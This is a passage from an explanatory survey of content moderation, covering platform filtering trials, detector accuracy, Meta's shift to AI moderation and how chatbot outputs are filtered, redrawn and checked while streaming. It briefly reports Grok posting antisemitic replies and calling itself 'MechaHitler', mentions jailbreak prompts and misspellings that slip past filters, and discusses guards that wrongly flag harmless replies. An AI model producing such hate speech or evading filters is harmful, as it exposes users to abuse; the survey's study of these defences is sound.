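*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. Filtering offensive comments had almost no effect on users' behaviour. In the first trial, in 2022, the filter could hide a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12%, most likely because people had already read many of them before anyone reported them.

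The second trial began in November 2023. Nextdoor scored posts and comments with Perspective almost as soon as members wrote them, and hid from the newsfeed any that scored 0.70 or more. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments by about 70%. The researchers also used Perspective to decide which posts counted as offensive, so these figures leave out any abuse that Perspective failed to recognise. Over the next 60 days, members with the filter visited, read and posted about as much as members without it, and they wrote just as many offensive posts.

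Grüning and Katsaros argue that a weak filter can't explain this result, since the second filter hid nearly everything it was meant to hide. But even without the filter, members saw only about one offensive post in every 1,700 and one offensive comment in every 400, whereas the browser extension hid one item in 14. The Nextdoor trial was large enough to detect effects less than half the size of the drop in engagement that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured. The results most likely differ because the extension hid more text, though its users were also unusual, since they were heavy desktop users who had volunteered for a study.

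On a site with little abuse, hiding it probably does the platform almost no harm. If there is more abuse, the platform can show people other posts in its place. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment with a feed that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters and favoured constructive dialogue. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

### Deleting a comment and telling the author

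In 2022, Facebook used two thresholds to enforce its rules against violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored above the lower threshold. It deleted comments that scored above the higher one, warned their authors, and suspended repeat offenders from posting for a day.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) uses these thresholds in place of an experiment, a method called regression discontinuity. Comments that score just above a threshold are nearly the same as those that score just below it, so if the people who wrote them behave differently afterwards, Facebook's action is the probable cause. The researchers, one of whom worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, studied 412 million English comments that adults in the United States posted between June and August 2022.

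Deletion reduced later rule-breaking. First-time offenders whose comments fell just short of deletion averaged 0.23 further hidden or deleted comments in the next week, and deletion cut this by 0.12, or about half. It also cut the number of comments they posted that week by about a third. After four weeks, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on how much people posted, but the reduction in rule-breaking remained. Hiding comments had no significant effect on rule-breaking or on how much people posted.

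Deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people in the same thread when it had 20 comments or fewer. Facebook did not tell these people about the deletion. Perhaps the argument died down when the author stopped replying.

Grüning and Katsaros think that deletion works better than hiding because the commenter is notified. This fits the data, since comments just below the deletion threshold were already hidden, and few readers would have seen them anyway. Nobody has yet tested this directly, for example by hiding comments at random and telling only half of the commenters. Some users may also have learned to word their threats so that Facebook's classifiers missed them, which would look the same as better behaviour in this study. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to notify users whose content they remove or demote.

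### How detectors perform on ordinary posts

Test collections usually contain far more abuse than a real platform does. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from one day, 21 September 2022, with 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

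The researchers then ran publicly available hate speech detectors, including Perspective's score for attacks on identity, and measured their average precision across all thresholds.

| Texts | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Test sentences for known difficulties | 87.2% |
| Existing academic datasets | 40% |
| Random tweets | 9.4% |

The drop is partly due to the low base rate. Random guessing would score about 0.7% on these tweets, so 9.4% is about thirteen times better than chance. But no detector had both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country. Many of the false alarms were tweets that quoted hate speech to question it.

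The detectors also often confused offensive tweets with hateful ones. Offensive tweets made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. A toxicity filter should flag many of these, so the study's results probably understate how well the detectors would filter toxicity. The study also covers detectors from August 2024, and the platforms' private models can use information that the researchers did not have, such as an author's history and readers' reports.

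Tonneau and colleagues also calculated how much work it would take to check the flagged tweets by hand. If moderators reviewed the highest-scoring 1% of tweets, they would find only 20% to 40% of the hate speech in most languages. Reviewing 10% would find 70% to 90% of it, but for English alone that means 5.1 million tweets a day. At ten seconds per tweet, this would take about 1,800 people working eight-hour shifts.

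In that study, two small general-purpose language models did worse than Perspective in all eight languages. Newer models seem much better, at least at detecting toxicity. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 766 posts from Reddit communities about AI. Half came from communities devoted to attacking, defending or debating AI, and half from general ones. Three researchers agreed on a label for each post, marking 112 as toxic. Eight language models classified the same posts using the same definition and rules.

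GPT-5.4-mini agreed most closely with the human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. Before the three researchers discussed their disagreements, their agreement with each other on the more heated half of the posts was 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale. GPT-5.4-mini caught 79% of the toxic posts (recall), and 73% of the posts it flagged were toxic (precision). The slightly older GPT-5-mini caught 98% of the toxic posts, but only half of the posts it flagged were toxic.

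Toxic posts appear to be much more common in these communities than is typical, which raises the precision figures. When Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on all the posts they had collected, it labelled 30% of those in the heated communities as toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. Its false alarm rate on the labelled sample was about 5%. On a site where 1% of posts were toxic, the same error rates would give a precision of 14%.

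### Meta's changes in 2025 and 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses automated systems to remove posts that clearly break its rules. It sends unclear cases to human reviewers, who prioritize them partly by how severe the possible harm is.

In January 2025, Meta decided it had been removing too much. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), its systems would keep looking for illegal content and severe violations, but it would rely more on users' reports for milder ones. If the insult about the cycle lane broke Meta's rules, it would now probably stay up until somebody reported it. Nextdoor's first trial shows the drawback of waiting for reports, since its filter did the same and prevented only 12% of views.

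Meta reported that mistakes had fallen by half by early 2025, while the prevalence of violating content stayed largely the same for most types of problem. For the third quarter of 2025, it put the precision of its removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Social Media Today objected that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes. Meta's figures also leave out the abuse it missed, and they combine all of its rules, so the precision for insults or harassment could be quite different.

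Meta has given language models a larger role in moderation. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, the models take posts out of the review queue when they are confident that the posts break no rules, which leaves moderators more time for the rest. In March 2026, the company announced that it would rely less on outside moderators. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that its newer AI tools "consistently perform better than our current methods". heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review. Meta planned to raise this to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026. The company says that people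 will still make the most complex and consequential decisions.

Language models cost more to run than small classifiers, so it makes sense to use them only on texts that need a closer look. For example, a small classifier could score a million comments and pass the 50,000 highest-scoring ones to a language model, which would send the hardest few thousand to people. The language model can clear acceptable comments that the classifier flagged, but it can't catch toxic ones that the classifier missed. If the classifier passes on 90% of toxic comments and the language model recognises 80% of those, the two together catch 72%.

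### The argument over automation

The main argument for automation is the number of posts. Twitter users posted about 375 million tweets on the day that Tonneau and colleagues studied. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take 130,000 people an eight-hour shift. Automated filters are also fast enough to act before most of a post's readers see it, and they can spare moderators from reading abuse all day.

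The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, accepts much of this. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) say the main benefit is relief for moderators, whose work is often badly paid and can devastate their mental health. They add that the people who label training data must read the same kind of material. However, labels can be reused, so one person's reading can help judge millions of later posts.

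EFF mainly worries that automated systems misunderstand context and remove legitimate speech. The Oversight Board (2024), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has raised the same concern about the removal of satire and of posts that condemn abuse or draw attention to it. Language models may handle context better than older classifiers, but only if the platform provides it. Zhang and colleagues gave the models they tested a post's title and text, but not the images, links or replies.

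Filters also make more errors in some languages than in others. EFF cites leaked documents saying that Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This must mean that 77% of the deletions were wrong, because otherwise Meta would have deleted most harmless Arabic posts. EFF wants companies to audit their systems regularly, especially for languages with little training data. Audits can show a company where to raise its threshold or send more posts to human reviewers, but they require reviewers who speak the language.

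Filtering can also erase evidence of war crimes, because videos and posts that document them can look like the extremist material that platforms delete. A platform could reduce this risk by hiding such posts from the public and keeping a copy for investigators.

EFF recommends that automated systems help moderators rather than replace them, and that people decide all appeals. Meta is moving away from the first recommendation. The second takes less work to follow, because moderators read only the posts whose authors object. It also matters more as language models take over the first review, because a second model of the same kind would probably repeat the first one's mistakes. But authors can appeal only decisions they know about. If the platform hides the comment about the cycle lane without telling its author, the author may assume that nobody wanted to reply.

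## Filtering what a language model writes

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help them reply to a neighbour who has complained about their barking dog, and the draft begins, "Only a miserable old fool would complain about a puppy." If a forum member had posted this sentence, the forum could publish it, hold it or remove it. A company that runs a chatbot can also discard the draft and have the model write another, without deleting anything a person wrote.

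### From the prompt to the reply

The company's application first runs a classifier on the prompt. If the prompt passes, the language model writes a reply, and the application checks that too. It usually checks the reply together with the prompt, because "Yes, use the whole bottle" could be harmless if the user asked about shampoo but dangerous if they asked about sleeping pills. The application then releases the reply, generates another, substitutes a stock reply such as "Sorry, I can't help with that", or rewrites the offending part.

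The dog owner may well have typed, "That idiot next door is moaning about my dog again." A strict check would block the prompt, even though the owner needs a polite reply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes Alibaba's guard models, suggests that the makers of test collections disagree about such cases. Some accept borderline prompts and rely on the model to answer safely, while others want to block any risky prompt, even if the reply would have been harmless.

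Checking both the prompt and the reply reduces misses but adds false alarms. Suppose the two checks make errors independently. If the first misses 20% of toxic exchanges and the second misses 30%, 6% get past both. If each wrongly stops 5% of acceptable exchanges, together they stop almost 10%. When the same classifier does both checks, it will often make the same mistakes in each, so the real miss rate is likely to be above 6%.

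Since 4 June 2026, developers have been able to get moderation scores for both the prompt and the reply in the same request that generates the reply from an OpenAI model, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Inline Moderation Scores in the Responses API* (2026). OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the classifier's outputs as an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. The categories include harassment and hate, but not rudeness as such. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers use this free service or build their own filter.

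The scores do not block anything. OpenAI tells developers to review them before showing the reply to a user, and to treat them as signals rather than automatic decisions. A refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harm involved. The check can also return an error, so developers have to decide whether to release unchecked replies.

Salesforce, which sells business software, also leaves the decision to developers. By default, it scores every generated reply and returns a flag with the scores, according to its *Toxicity Scoring with Models API*. It warns that a negative result means only that the classifier detected no toxicity, and that regional language makes detection harder.

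### Drawing another reply

The simplest way to redraw has four steps:

1. Generate a draft and score it.
2. If the score is below the threshold, release the draft.
3. Otherwise, generate a new draft from the same prompt, up to K drafts in total.
4. If all K drafts fail, release the one with the lowest score.

If the filter rejects each draft with probability r, it rejects all K drafts with probability r^K. With four drafts, that probability is 6% for r = 0.5 and 66% for r = 0.9. The average number of drafts is (1 − r^K) ÷ (1 − r), or 1.9 in the first case and 3.4 in the second.

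To find how much toxicity remains, let b be the share of the model's drafts for a given prompt that are toxic, m the filter's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. The filter rejects the toxic drafts that it catches and the acceptable ones that it wrongly flags:

r = b × (1 − m) + (1 − b) × f

The drafts that pass are the toxic ones it misses and the acceptable ones it leaves alone. The toxic share of these is:

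toxic share of accepted drafts = b × m ÷ (1 − r)

K does not appear in this formula, because each new draft has the same chances as the last. It matters only for how often the application reaches step 4. If t is the toxic share of the replies released at that step, then overall:

toxic share of all replies = (1 − r^K) × b × m ÷ (1 − r) + r^K × t

If the application releases a stock reply at step 4 instead, t is zero. If it releases the lowest-scoring draft, t should be no higher than the toxic share of all rejected drafts, which is b × (1 − m) ÷ r. The table shows the toxic share of all replies for a filter with a 20% miss rate and a 2% false alarm rate.

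| Toxic share of drafts | Stock reply after one rejection | Up to four drafts, then stock reply | Up to four drafts, then lowest-scoring draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 16% | Up to 19% |
| 95% | 19% | 53% | Up to 86% |

Redrawing lets more toxic replies through than sending a stock reply after the first rejection, because the classifier may miss toxicity in each new draft. For the ordinary prompt in the first row, the difference is negligible, and redrawing spares 2.8% of users a stock reply. The application should give up early on a prompt that keeps provoking toxic drafts, which it can recognise by the repeated rejections.

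An operator who controls the model can also make its replies easier to filter. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) proposes training the model to avoid replies that score near the filter's threshold, where the filter is most likely to block a harmless reply or let a toxic one through.

### Replacing or rewriting the reply

A stock reply is safe and easy to produce, but it doesn't help the user, and after a false alarm it withholds an acceptable answer. The model's own refusals are more helpful because they can explain the problem or suggest an alternative, but a filter may flag them for mentioning the problem. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that detects refusals separately and counts them as safe. This would be risky if the guard classified a reply as a plain refusal when it refuses in the first sentence but complies in the second.

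Rewriting keeps the useful part of a reply. In *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) first estimate how much each word contributes to a classifier labeling a text toxic. They then hide the words that contribute most and have a language model fill the gaps, until the classifier labels the text non-toxic. In one example, the method changed a swear word to "hell" and "you" to "they". Because the second change altered whom the sentence was about, the researchers added a step that measures which replacements mattered most to the new label, then starts again to try to keep more of the original.

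Bhan and colleagues compared their method with three others on three datasets. In automatic and human evaluations, their method removed toxicity accurately and preserved the rest of the meaning better than older methods.

A rewriting method that makes the smallest change needed to flip a classifier's verdict could simply turn "idiot" into "idi0t", as people do to get past a filter. The method therefore has to check that the result is natural language and that the insult is gone. Bhan and colleagues discuss the risk that people will misuse such tools and favour keeping a person involved. Rewriting also can't repair a polite reply whose content is harmful, such as instructions for reading a flatmate's messages, because removing the harmful content would remove the whole reply.

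### An early test of redrawing

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues tested the four-step algorithm on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model was small by today's standards, and its developers had trained it only to continue web text, not to be a polite assistant. Its toxicity rates are therefore a poor guide to those of current chatbots, but the comparison between methods is still useful.

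They allowed four drafts and accepted only those that scored below 0.01. The formula for the best threshold gives 0.01 if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is more plausible for a chatbot than for a forum, because a false alarm usually only delays the reply while the model writes another draft.

They measured the results with *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), the collection of 100,000 sentence openings. Its makers had drawn sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and split each one into an opening and an ending. The model being tested continues each opening 25 times, for 20 tokens each. A token is a word or part of a word. Perspective then scores the continuations, and researchers summarise the scores in three ways:

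- *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.
- *Probability of toxicity* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5.
- *Toxic fraction*, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* uses as its main measure, is the share of all continuations that count as toxic.

Welbl and colleagues reported the first two. This table gives the probability of toxicity for their main methods. Steering shifts the model's internal state away from toxic text as the model writes. They tested steering on a tenth of the prompts because it is slow.

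| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Steering | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Strictest filter on training data | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Filter on the output | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Both filters | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The figure of 0.31 is the chance that at least one of 25 filtered replies is toxic, not the share of replies that are toxic. If every reply has the same probability p of being toxic, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^25. A result of 0.87 then corresponds to a toxic share of about 8%, and 0.31 to about 1.5%. On non-toxic prompts, the share falls from 2.3% to 0.2%. The true shares are somewhat higher, because some prompts provoke far more toxicity than others.

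Filtering the output worked better than removing 78% of the training data. It also left the model unchanged, whereas the strictest training filter reduced the model's ability to predict text to about that of a model a third of its size.

Prediction error, or loss, is a poor way to detect harm from an output filter. Suppose a filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, however toxic the classifier rates it. Filtering then can't reduce the probability of any text to less than ε times its original value, so the loss per token for a text of n tokens rises by at most −ln(ε) ÷ n. With ε at 1% and 100 tokens, that is about 0.05, compared with a total loss of about 2.4. A filter could therefore suppress 99% of replies on some subject and hardly affect the loss. The same study found that filtering the training data deprived the model of text by and about minorities.

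### What human raters thought

Welbl and colleagues also had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per method. The raters saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation made it more toxic. They largely agreed with Perspective about which methods worked best, so the methods did reduce toxicity.

The agreement did not hold for the highest-scoring texts from strongly detoxified models, most of which were false alarms. Of the texts scoring above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter, 30% contained the word "gay". Once a model's probability of toxicity is near zero, we can therefore learn little from lowering it further, because many of the remaining high scores may be false alarms.

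The 20-token limit also caused some errors, because it can cut a word short and leave "ass", which a classifier may score as an insult. Welbl and colleagues gave their raters longer texts that ended with complete sentences, and found that people and Perspective agreed more as the texts got longer.

### When the filter grades itself

If Welbl and colleagues had used Perspective with the same threshold both to filter replies and to grade them, every reply that passed the filter would have counted as non-toxic by definition. For the prompt where half the drafts are toxic, if the filter missed a fifth of the toxic drafts and sent a stock reply after four rejections, 16% of the replies would be toxic. The measured toxicity would still be zero, as it would be with a much worse classifier.

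Welbl and colleagues avoided this by filtering with a BERT classifier they fine-tuned themselves. But they trained it on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had labelled, so it probably missed some of the same toxic text as Perspective. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same classifier to filter a chatbot's replies and to calculate how safe they are. Bhan and colleagues also score their rewrites with the classifier that guided the rewriting, though they add a human evaluation.

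Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and described a longer version of this loop. Researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, trained classifiers or steering methods such as DExperts on those labels, and then scored the results with Perspective. If Perspective wrongly scores a harmless phrase as toxic, a model that learns to avoid the phrase gets a better score. Hartmann and colleagues did not run experiments to measure how much this distorted published results.

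With an independent grader, a perfect score is no longer guaranteed, but the score still depends on which grader the researchers choose. Alibaba's team trained a small chatbot using Qwen3Guard's classifications as part of its reward, and used other models to evaluate its safety. WildGuard classified 98.1% of the replies as safe, while a large general-purpose model classified 86.5% as safe. Without human labels for the same replies, we can't tell which figure is more accurate.

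A grader that changes over time causes a different problem. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective in February 2023, more than two years after the dataset's release. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. The paper reports a 49% drop in toxic prompts, but its table shows a fall from 21,744 to 11,676, which is 46%. A researcher who compared a new filter's 2023 scores with scores published in 2020 could have seen a large improvement even if the filter did nothing.

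This affected published comparisons. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts of 37 models in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which had been running for only about six months. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank. One of OpenAI's models rose from 35th place to 23rd, though its texts were unchanged. For one recent detoxification method, expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same texts.

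Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring old texts whenever researchers compare them with new ones. Nobody will be able to do this with Perspective after it closes. They also suggest that benchmarks keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it each time they add a model, to detect changes in the classifier. Rescoring a fixed set would also help developers who use OpenAI's moderation service, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration.

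### Checking the reply as the model writes it

Chatbots usually show a reply while the model is still writing it. *PGuard* (2026) points out that a check at the end can't protect someone who has already read the harmful part. OpenAI's moderation scores have this limitation because they arrive only after the model has finished. A developer who relies on them has to hold back the whole reply or accept that users may read some of it before it is checked.

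*SentGuard* (2026) proposes a compromise. It checks each sentence while the model writes the next one, and releases only sentences that pass. The dog owner would get the reply slightly late but would never see the line about the miserable old fool. The application could also have the model generate a replacement for that sentence. Once text is on the screen, the application can only stop the reply or delete the text, and a reply that breaks off halfway may confuse the reader.

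The streaming version of Qwen3Guard is a language model with two small classifiers attached to its final layer. One classifies the prompt, and the other labels the reply safe, controversial or unsafe after each new token.

To train the streaming version, Alibaba's team needed to know where in a reply the harm begins. They cut off unsafe replies after each token and had several language models continue them. If the full-text version of Qwen3Guard judged at least 85% of the continuations unsafe or controversial, the last token before the cut became a candidate for the start of the harm. Some models write harmful continuations of almost any opening, so another language model then checked whether the harm had begun by that point. The report describes the loss of accuracy compared with the full-text version as modest. The streaming version is likely to repeat some of the full-text version's mistakes,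 because it learned from that version's labels.

Frequent checks give a guard more chances to raise a false alarm. In the tests in *NExT-Guard* (2026), a reply counts as unsafe if a streaming guard flags it at any point. If a guard wrongly flagged 0.1% of tokens and its errors were independent, it would wrongly stop 26% of acceptable 300-token replies. The real figure would be lower, because consecutive checks cover nearly the same text and tend to give the same result. *SentGuard* still argues that checking every token leads to unstable decisions and frequent false alarms, and that fragments are hard to judge. For example, "Only a miserable" could begin an insult or a remark about the weather.

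Another approach, used in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), is to train a guard to estimate from the text alone how harmful the likely continuations of an unfinished reply are. This guard intervened on time more often than a comparable one that looked for the point where harm begins, and it missed fewer unsafe replies.

The monitor in *AERIC* (2026) instead reads the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token as it writes. It combines three scores. One estimates whether harmful text is about to begin, and another how far the reply has drifted from safe answers to the same prompt. A third recognises supportive or cautious replies and counts against an alarm, so that a sensitive conversation does not trigger the monitor just because it is emotional. The monitor then smooths the combined score:

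new average = 0.3 × latest score + 0.7 × previous average

A single odd token therefore has a limited effect. In the test on bad advice, the monitor had an 86% chance of scoring a random harmful reply higher than a random harmless one, compared with 82% for Qwen3Guard's streaming version. In a test on harmful dialogue, the figures were 71% and 68%. The monitor made the chatbot only 2.3% slower, because it reuses numbers the chatbot has already computed. Qwen3Guard's streaming version, which is a second language model, made the chatbot 79% slower.

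*AERIC* also reports that the monitor raised an alarm within 64 tokens for 64% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 11% for Qwen3Guard. This is weaker evidence, because the test did not check whether the replies were harmful, and an alarm would be wrong if the chatbot refused the request. The monitor raised an alarm within eight tokens for 57.5% of the requests, so it may have been reacting mostly to the prompts. Only operators who run the model themselves can use this method, since it needs access to hidden states.

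Hidden states can also guide a system in redrawing parts of a reply. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes a system that draws several candidates for the next piece of text and estimates how likely each one is to lead to a safe reply. It keeps the first candidate whose estimate is above a threshold, or the best one if none passes. The user never sees the rejected candidates, so nothing has to be removed from the screen.

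### Small guards and guards that reason

A guard that checks every sentence has to be fast. Its speed depends on its size and on how much it writes. Zaratiana and colleagues timed the first four guards in the table on texts of 64 tokens. The last two times come from *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), which used a different graphics card and different texts, so they are comparable only with each other.

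| Guard | Parameters | What it produces | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | Scores for all its labels at once | 26 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | One word, yes or no | 85 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | A short written verdict | 421 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | A short written verdict | 426 ms |
| ResponseGuard | 2 billion | One score | 68 ms |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 3 billion | About 238 tokens, mostly reasoning | 10,120 ms |

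ShieldGemma is almost seven times as large as the smaller Qwen3Guard model but five times as fast, because it produces only one word. GLiGuard is an encoder, like BERT, and generates no text. It processes the list of possible labels together with the text it classifies.

GLiGuard's average F1 on responses was 82.7%, compared with 84.1% for the larger Qwen3Guard, which took 16 times as long. But GLiGuard's performance relative to other guards varied widely by dataset. It scored 84.5% on SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts and responses on which no other guard exceeded 71%. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, it scored 74.3%, compared with WildGuard's 94.7%. Zaratiana and colleagues acknowledge that GLiGuard is too sensitive to alarming words in harmless text. An operator whose users often discuss crime or medicine might prefer the slower guard.

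Na argues similarly against guards that reason before they reach a verdict. ResponseGuard, which handles both text and images, gives a score without reasoning. Its average F1 on responses was 77.3%, slightly above the 76.6% of the reasoning guard it was compared with. On prompts, the reasoning guard scored higher, 78.7% to 75.9%, mainly because it did better on images. ResponseGuard's checks on a 20-sentence reply would take about 1.4 seconds in total, and the reasoning guard's would take more than three minutes.

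Na also had the reasoning guard redo its reasoning on the same texts, and only 2.5% of its verdicts changed between attempts. Na takes this as a sign that the reasoning may add little, but sound reasoning would also reach the same verdict each time. The two guards are also built on different models, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reasoning. A clearer practical drawback is that nearly all the reasoning guard's scores are 0 or 1. An operator therefore can't adjust its threshold gradually, and under a 1% limit on false alarms the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

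Na suggests using a reasoning guard on ambiguous prompts, where the user waits for it only once, and a fast guard on the reply. In a test of sentence-by-sentence checking, ResponseGuard stopped 95% of harmful replies before they finished, typically after 7% of the text. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. If 1% of a chatbot's replies were harmful, about 97% of interruptions would be mistakes. At that setting, an operator would do better to pause a flagged reply for a second check than to end it.

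## How user-generated and model-generated text differ

The sentence "Only a miserable old fool would complain about a puppy" could be a forum post, part of a message to a chatbot or part of a chatbot's reply. A classifier given only this sentence will score it the same in all three cases. But how it should be handled depends on who wrote it, what it was replying to, how common toxic text is in that setting, what the operator can do about it and who is legally responsible.

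### Comments, prompts and replies

Chatbot prompts are user-generated text, but they differ from social media comments. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *TOXICCHAT* that people on social media mostly state their views, while people who write to a chatbot ask questions or give instructions. A toxic prompt can therefore be worded as a friendly request.

A classifier can usually judge a comment alone or with its thread. It has to judge a prompt by what the user requests, and a model's reply together with the prompt. The 18 guards that Wu and colleagues compared did somewhat better on prompts than on replies.

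Reading the prompt can also mislead a guard. Lek and colleagues use Bayes' rule to separate what the prompt contributes from what the reply contributes:

odds that the exchange is unsafe = starting odds × prompt ratio × reply ratio

The prompt ratio is the prompt's probability in unsafe exchanges divided by its probability in safe ones. The reply ratio is the same for the reply, given the prompt. Suppose the starting odds are even, an abusive request is 30 times as probable in unsafe exchanges, and the chatbot's refusal is 10 times as probable in safe ones. The odds for the whole exchange are 1 × 30 × 0.1, or 3 to 1 that it is unsafe. A guard that reports this as its verdict on the reply will block the refusal, even though the refusal is evidence of safety. When Lek and colleagues tested how much prompts affect verdicts on replies, LLaDA-Guard's verdict changed in 6% of cases and WildGuard's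 in about 30%. Guards with separate templates for prompts and replies largely avoided the problem.

Models also seem to write toxic text more repetitively than people do. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, disabled the refusals of several open models and had them rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones. People's toxic versions of the same sentences contained 390 different insults, and the models' versions contained between 293 and 367. The difference in repetition was larger. One model used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. The models' instructions asked for profanity, which may explain some of the repetition.

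The base rate of toxic text varies more between chatbots than between chatbots and websites. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) sent nine models the same 1,836 requests for text about identity groups. Half of the requests asked for something negative, and two thirds used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote hate speech in 68% of its replies. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS wrote none, so any flag on their replies would have been a false alarm. The rate also depends on what users write. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that more toxic prompts generally brought more toxic replies.

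If a classifier wrongly flags a chatbot's reply, the user may only have to wait for another draft. If it wrongly flags a prompt, the user gets no answer, and a false alarm on a forum post removes something a person wanted to say.

### Hard cases

A classifier trained on comments would probably give a low score to "Could you please write five cruel jokes about my colleague's weight?" because the wording is polite. Posted on a forum, the sentence is in poor taste but contains no joke about anyone, whereas a chatbot given the same sentence could write five. The operator can block the prompt, or let the model respond and check the reply. Checking the reply is usually better if the model is likely to refuse.

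A chatbot may repeat a slur while refusing to use it. A classifier that reads only the reply will probably flag it. A guard model that also reads the prompt can recognise the refusal, provided the abusive prompt does not bias its classification of the reply.

A translation can repeat an insult without endorsing it. If a user asks a chatbot to translate a neighbour's note from Spanish, the correct answer may be "You're an idiot." A filter that replaces this with a stock reply keeps the user from learning what the neighbour wrote. But a user could also ask for a translation in order to send the insult to somebody else, and the exchange might look almost the same. One practical rule is to compare the translation with the original and act only if the translation is more toxic. This still lets some users translate abuse they intend to send, though they had already written it.

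If a user copies a chatbot's insult into a forum, a model wrote the words but a person chose to publish them. The forum can apply its usual rules, because readers are insulted either way. Separate rules for machine-written posts would also be hard to enforce, because such posts are hard to recognise. *When Detection Fails* (2025) tested methods for telling a model's social media posts from people's. With false alarms held to 1%, general methods caught fewer than 8% of the posts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while a classifier trained for the purpose caught between 71% and 93%. *Unmasking the Imposters* (Tuck and Verma, 2024) found that machine-written tweets were harder to recognise when they came from models without safety training. Those models are also the most likely to write abuse, so a forum that relied on recognising machine-written posts would tend to miss the worst ones.

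Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, publishes its own text through an account on X, where it replies to users who mention it. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI, which had bought X that spring, deleted posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts. Four days later, the company blamed a change to the code that supplied Grok's instructions. According to xAI, the change was active for 16 hours and made Grok likely to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. The company said it had removed the code and restructured the system.

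X could also have deleted a person's posts or held them for review, but only a model's operator can fix the instructions that led to the text. With a filter alone, Grok would have kept generating the same replies.

### ToxicChat: what people type to a chatbot

Lin and colleagues built ToxicChat from messages that people sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. They used only the first message of each conversation. Of the dataset's 10,166 prompts, 7.1% are toxic, and about a quarter of those are jailbreaks.

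Four researchers labelled the data, using Perspective to save work. They counted any prompt that it scored below about 0.04 as non-toxic without reading it. In a trial, this rule had missed one of 48 toxic prompts. They then split the data in half for training and testing, and evaluated classifiers only on the test prompts that people had labelled. The lower part of the table compares results from the same small encoder trained on different datasets.

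| Classifier or training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3% | 11.7% | 20.6% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 11.6% |
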